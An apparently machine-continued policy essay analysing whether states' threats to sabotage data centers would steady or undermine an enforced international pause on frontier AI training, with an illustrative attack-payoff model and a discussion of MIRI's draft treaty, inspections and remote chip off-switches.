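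Under these rules, Russia's claim that the Kyiv sites carried military data could, if true, justify some of its strikes, but each site needs its own evidence. Iran's list of 18 companies is a poor legal basis for an attack because the rules depend on a building's use, not its owner. Zelensky's "in kind" explanation is not a legal justification either, since the treaty forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that each Yandex site contributed to Russia's military action. Balakovo raises a separate problem because it is close to a nuclear power plant. The treaty restricts attacks even on military objectives near such plants if the attacks might release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. No damage was reported at the plant or the nearby dam.

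It is harder to determine whether a site that trains frontier models is a military objective. Its "purpose" can include an intended future use, so plans to give the finished model to the armed forces might make the site a military objective. But destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage, which is difficult to show while the model is still being trained. American lawyers define military objectives more broadly than most and accept attacks on some economic targets that sustain a war effort. A state denied AI chips could cite that American view to defend an attack on such a site.

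All of this applies once a war has started. In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's permission. A state that bombed a data center because it could not buy chips could not plausibly claim either.

### Chip denial and the limits of the comparison

Chip denial does not seem to have motivated any of these attacks. Iran had gone without advanced American chips for years, and it attacked American data centers only after the United States and Israel bombed it. Russia attacked Ukraine, which neither makes the leading chips nor decides who gets them.

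Russia had a grievance about chips at the time. On September 29, the same day its Defense Ministry announced two more strikes on Kyiv data centers, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said that difficulty buying modern AI chips was the biggest reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China. Sberbank responded by negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, while Russian companies kept importing Western equipment through intermediaries. No one has shown that Russia attacked a data center in any of the countries that withhold the chips. This fits the older pattern, in which states that are denied a technology buy it, smuggle it or build it themselves.

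The 2026 record is only weak evidence that chip denial would never lead to sabotage. Neither Iran nor Russia was close to the frontier, so chip denial did not deprive either of a realistic chance at superintelligence. Sberbank estimates that its models are up to nine months behind the leaders, and other Russian estimates of the lag are much longer. No coalition had imposed an enforced pause on either country, and neither government is known to have believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage when such conditions hold.

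The targets also differed, since most were ordinary cloud or telecommunications sites. Yandex did train language models at two of its sites, but they were not frontier models. Governments might respond quite differently to damage to a bank's records, which is immediate and public, than to an attack on a training run, which mainly affects what a company can release months later.

A government whose cities are already under attack risks little by attacking a data center, while an excluded state at peace with the coalition would be starting a war. But the attacks suggest that a war begun for reasons other than chips would quickly spread to data centers.

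None of the attacks hit a nuclear-armed leader in AI. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit five data centers in Russia, the state with the most nuclear warheads, and Russia did not use them in response. That makes it harder to argue that any drone strike on a nuclear power's data centers would be suicidal. But Russia had already tolerated years of strikes on its refineries and air bases, and its leaders did not think their country's future depended on Yandex. American leaders might see an attack on New Carlisle or Colossus 2 very differently, especially if it came in peacetime and they believed the lead in AI was at stake.

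## Does the threat steady or undermine an enforced pause?

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM for a race between two vulnerable AI projects, but in an enforced pause usually only the coalition has such a project. The excluded state can threaten sabotage to make the coalition stop training too, or to get chips. Whether that threat steadies the pause depends mainly on how the coalition uses its own chips and how much the excluded state can find out about that use.

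### When an attack would pay

As an illustration, suppose the excluded state follows a simple rule. An attack pays when the chance that it works (*p*), times the loss it averts (*L*), exceeds the expected cost of retaliation (*C*):

*p* × *L* > *C*

The loss is what the state expects to suffer if it does nothing, on a scale where 100 means losing its independence. The table applies the rule to three kinds of pause using invented numbers.

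| What the coalition does | Chance the attack works | Loss averted | Chance × loss | Cost of retaliation | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies chips and keeps training | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Stops too, and lets the excluded state check | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 20 | No |
| Says it has stopped, but keeps its chips and may resume | 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 20 | Yes |

Even under a verified pause, the excluded state loses 10 rather than zero, because it goes without chips and stays behind. The 40 in the last row is the state's expected loss if it saw a one-in-three chance that the coalition would secretly resume (a third of 100 plus two-thirds of 10).

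The chance of success doubles in the last row because a pause can stop the coalition from replacing destroyed chips. In a race, new chips soon replace lost ones. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China could limit chip production to replacing old chips and modest growth. A coalition that lost half its chips under such a limit would be short of them for years, unless it lifted the limit. If the pause capped only training and chip factories kept running at full speed, the chance of success would stay near 0.3. The attack would no longer be worthwhile, since 0.3 × 40 is only 12.

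The higher chance would not by itself endanger a verified pause, because 0.6 × 10 is 6, still far below 20. But a heavily sanctioned state might expect to lose only 5 from retaliation, which would make attacking worthwhile even during a verified pause.

### If the coalition keeps training

A coalition that denies chips to others while it trains its own frontier models gives the excluded state the strongest reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, can't see its progress, or think they might win. If chip denial works, the excluded state won't think it might win. It will probably also understand the stakes better, since a government that cannot buy chips will ask why the coalition thinks they matter so much.

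Sabotage could gain the excluded state some time, but probably not enough to catch up. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack if it could destroy enough to remove the American lead, hoping that neither side would let the fighting turn nuclear. That reasoning fits China, which is months behind, much better than Russia, which is years behind and would still be behind after a successful strike. Russia would have to value the delay itself, or hope that some other development would help it in the meantime.

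If the threat made the coalition stop training, it would produce the general halt that the coalition had declined to accept. This is the best argument that sabotage could serve the purpose of a pause, and it is a serious one for anyone who fears losing control of AI. But a coalition that keeps training presumably expects to gain a great deal soon, or thinks somebody else will build superintelligence if it does not. It would more likely guard its data centers and speed up. The threat would then leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the coalition to persuade other states that its chip policy was about safety.

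### If the coalition stops and lets the excluded state check

Chip denial can make it easier for the coalition to stop. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival would go ahead, even though this would risk everyone's survival. If chip denial cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would be safer stopping.

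An excluded state that could confirm the halt would gain little from sabotage. It might still attack to punish the coalition, force it to sell chips, or slow a later restart. But an attack might push the coalition to resume training, so even a state with no frontier project of its own could lose something valuable, the pause itself. The simple rule omits this risk, and including it would make an attack during a verified pause even less attractive.

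The threat of sabotage can help sustain a pause. The excluded state can promise to attack only if the coalition resumes large training runs, and the coalition can avoid the attack by keeping the pause. Inspectors could detect a large run far more easily than they could judge how close a laboratory was to fully autonomous research, so this threat comes much nearer to meeting Abecassis's conditions on red lines than one tied to autonomous research would. It would also give leaders who wanted to maintain the pause an argument against companies that wanted to end it.

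The arrangement would still be unequal. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, members could keep using existing AI models on monitored chips, while states outside it would depend on whatever access members allowed them. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. An excluded state might accept that disadvantage for three years but find it intolerable after fifteen, particularly if its companies were losing business to competitors with better AI.

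### If the excluded state cannot check

A threat restrains a government only if complying makes that government safer. If a coalition has paused but cannot prove that it has, it faces the same danger as one that is cheating, so the threat gives it no reason to maintain the pause.

The illustration gives a rough idea of how much suspicion would be dangerous. Let *q* be the probability the excluded state assigns to the coalition secretly resuming. The expected loss is 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 + 90*q*. With a 0.6 chance of success and a loss of 20 from retaliation, attacking is worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 26%. With a 0.3 chance of success, *q* has to exceed 63%. Limiting chip production makes a pause more thorough, but by these numbers it also makes an unverified pause much more fragile.

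Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful that restraint can survive mistrust. They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will race with probability *q* expects 10(1 − *q*) points from restraint and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* from racing, so on these numbers it should hold back unless *q* exceeds eight-ninths.

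The result depends on how much both sides value mutual restraint. If it were worth 3 points instead of 10, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. An excluded state probably values restraint closer to 3 points than 10, because the pause keeps it permanently behind. It also lacks the chips to race, so its alternative to restraint is sabotage, which the example does not cover.

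History suggests that states can tolerate considerable suspicion when the other side is dangerous enough. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program after signing it. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but it did not bomb the laboratories. In the terms of the illustration, the harm from retaliation was far above 20. The United States also had its own nuclear deterrent, which Soviet biological weapons could not eliminate. An excluded state that expected superintelligence to neutralize its deterrent would tolerate less suspicion.

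### Proposals that put force behind a halt

Some supporters of a halt think it would fail unless states were ready to stop violators by force. In a 2023 op-ed in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis's MIRI essay points out that this assumes governments can detect a dangerous level of AI progress and that destroying the site would prevent AI that is smarter than humans.

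Chip denial should make rogue data centers rarer and smaller, but a state with its own chip industry could still build one. If China were outside the agreement, Huawei's site at Horinger would be an obvious candidate. China could respond to an airstrike there by hitting data centers in Japan or hacking American ones. Retaliation could come quickly, as it did in 2026, when Ukraine took about two weeks to retaliate against Russian data centers. Yudkowsky was prepared to risk nuclear war to some degree to prevent large training runs. A government that thought extinction unlikely would not take that risk, so the coalition might bomb weak violators and tolerate nuclear-armed ones. That policy would offer little protection if one superintelligence anywhere is enough for disaster.

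Barnett and Scher describe a scenario much like MAIM, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". It stays stable only if states can detect and disable a rival's project within the breakout time, which is how long the rival would need to get secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped battleships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. They could also delete their most capable models, though this would be hard to verify. Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

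An enforced pause would make breakout times very unequal. The excluded state would need years to build a competitive chip industry, while a coalition with intact data centers could restart training within weeks. The coalition would hardly need to threaten sabotage, but the excluded state would need sabotage methods that it could use at short notice, that worked quickly, and that the coalition had not already blocked. The excluded state's threat would therefore do more to steady the pause if the coalition gave up some of its own capacity, so that a restart took long enough for others to notice and object.

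Outsiders could monitor Abecassis's earlier red lines, at advanced chipmaking and large clusters of chips, far more easily than research. The MIRI essay accepts that such limits would delay some of AI's benefits. The coalition has already crossed both lines. If they applied only to newcomers, the coalition would be threatening an excluded state's factories and ordinary cloud services years before that state could build anything dangerous, and the state could threaten Taiwan's chip factories in return. If the lines applied to everybody, the coalition would have to shut its largest sites or put them under outside control. The excluded state's threat would then enforce a rule that both sides were following, which would make it much easier to justify.

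### What MIRI's draft agreement would do to outsiders

The treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, sets out the most detailed terms for a halt backed by force. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Within 120 days, they would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement.

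A treaty member with credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are meant as a last resort, and the attacker would have to publish what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The treaty would also presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was aiming at superintelligence, so an excluded state could become a target for training a model that American companies would have considered ordinary in 2024.

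The United States and China would lead this coalition together, so China would help enforce the pause. That makes it very different from a coalition built on today's export controls. The two countries could put great pressure on other states to join, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to do so. Russia might be the most dangerous holdout, since it has little frontier AI to give up but thousands of nuclear warheads.

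The treaty does little about a holdout that threatens to retaliate. Members promise not to retaliate for a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression, but states outside the treaty have made no such promise. Gathering the chips in a few known places is supposed to help members disable them if a member cheats, but it would also reduce the number of sites an outsider would need to attack.

In making a legal case for force, Scher and colleagues reason that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, so self-defense may require acting first. An excluded state that suspected the coalition of resuming development could use the same argument to justify attacking the coalition's data centers. The argument would be weak from either side without strong evidence of imminent danger, but a coalition that had written it into a treaty would find it hard to object.

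An excluded state could escape all this by joining. Members can buy chips for monitored sites, and the treaty presumes that such sales will be approved. Members can also leave with 12 months' notice, but they must first hand over or disable their large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that distrusts the coalition may see this as a trap, since it would be weaker after leaving than if it had never joined. The treaty therefore offers more to a state that mainly wants to use AI than to one that wants to be sure nobody can dominate it.

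### Inspection rights

An excluded state that could inspect the coalition's data centers would have much less reason to attack them. The MIRI draft contains a possible model. A member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, which the host must open within 24 hours, and each country may face up to 20 of these a year. But the United States and China must both approve every inspection, and non-members have no right to request one. To reassure an excluded state, the coalition would have to grant it a fixed number of inspections that need no approval.

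Inspectors also need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a cluster of 100,000 H100s and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 could exceed it in about 12 days. A run 100 times the limit would take that cluster more than three years, and leading developers had already completed larger runs by 2025. An excluded state that mainly feared domination could therefore accept some uncertainty about small sites.

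This would become less reassuring as algorithms improved. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a training run would need about an eightieth of the computing power it does now. The coalition would therefore have to show that it had stopped the relevant research as well as the training. The draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and would place auditors in some organizations. An excluded state might ask to take part, but it could never be sure that it had met everyone doing the relevant research.

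The coalition's most serious objection would be that a state threatening sabotage could use its inspectors to plan an attack. Some checks reveal less than a visit from inspectors. With 2025 methods, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. The coalition could therefore install network cables too slow for large training runs but fast enough for its existing services. A neutral state could confirm that the cables were still in place, and cameras and power meters could help too. None of this would stop the coalition from cheating at a secret site, but it would make cheating at the largest sites slower and easier to spot.

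Writing in December 2024, Katzke and Futerman expected verification to work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That was harder to believe by late 2026, when leading laboratories were using AI agents for much of their research. An inspector might struggle to tell agents doing forbidden research from agents writing software for a bank. A pause that bans large training runs would be easier to check than one that also bans AI research by existing models.

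### Advance notice and limits on hacking

The coalition would lose little by telling the excluded state about permitted training runs. As steps toward their treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China notify each other before major runs and exchange confidential lists of their data centers every year. A good precedent is the 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. An excluded state that received such notices would be less likely to panic when a data center suddenly began to draw more power, for example to train a medical model.

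A coalition that meant to cheat would not announce the run. Notice can prevent false alarms about honest behavior, but it helps catch violations only if the excluded state has another way to detect unannounced runs. A saboteur would also learn from the notice when an attack would do the most damage. For both reasons, notice makes most sense as an addition to inspections.

The same preparatory steps include a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and hospitals. If an excluded state joined in, a dispute over chips would be less likely to leave a city without power. But the promise does not mention data centers, and the final treaty would allow members to hack a project they considered dangerous. An outsider could reasonably object that it was giving up cyberattacks while the coalition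 kept the right to use them.

A promise that did cover data centers would be very hard to enforce, because spying and sabotage usually start with the same kind of intrusion. It might also make the pause harder to verify. The MIRI draft lists hacking among the ways members may check on one another, and an excluded state without inspection rights would depend on hacking even more. If that state kept the promise and still felt threatened, it would have fewer options short of drones and missiles. A promise not to shut down power plants that serve the public would restrict states less, and everybody would notice if someone broke it.

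### Assurances against domination

Even a fully verified pause must eventually end, and the excluded state may worry most about what happens then. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. The reassurance would not have to be complete, because a rival already unsure whether such dominance is possible might need only a little more confidence to hold back. In the illustration, an unverified pause becomes safe if reassurance lowers the expected loss from 40 to below about 33.

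Most of the obvious assurances are weak. Leaders would be embarrassed to break a public promise, but a government that had just gained overwhelming power might not care. Patell and Guest note that an aggressive government would also make a large sacrifice to show good faith, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate. The United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a foreign government would struggle to verify that no version without this restriction existed.

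Patell and Guest see somewhat more promise in penalties that a state would face only if it broke its word. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A pause also eases the power shift problem, because the coalition would not yet be rich and strong enough for losing the chips to be trivial, and it would need them to resume. An excluded state that suspected cheating could, instead of attacking, ask the host to cut the connection.

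A suitable host would be hard to find. The country would have to be strong enough to resist American pressure, yet trusted not to keep the chips for itself or pass them to the excluded state. It would also have to be safe from attack, which the Gulf states were not in 2026. Leaders also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A restrained government may be followed by an aggressive one, or may itself become aggressive as it nears dominance. An assurance that depends on the character of today's leaders may therefore be worth little in ten years.

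A remote off-switch would depend less on anyone's character or on finding a host. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let either permanently disable the other's chips. With such a switch, an excluded state could disable in seconds what it could hardly disable with dozens of missiles, so the coalition would almost certainly refuse to give it one. The coalition could more easily accept a switch that stopped the chips for only a few weeks while inspectors investigated. The excluded state could misuse it to interrupt ordinary AI services, but not to destroy anything, and the coalition could then take the switch back.
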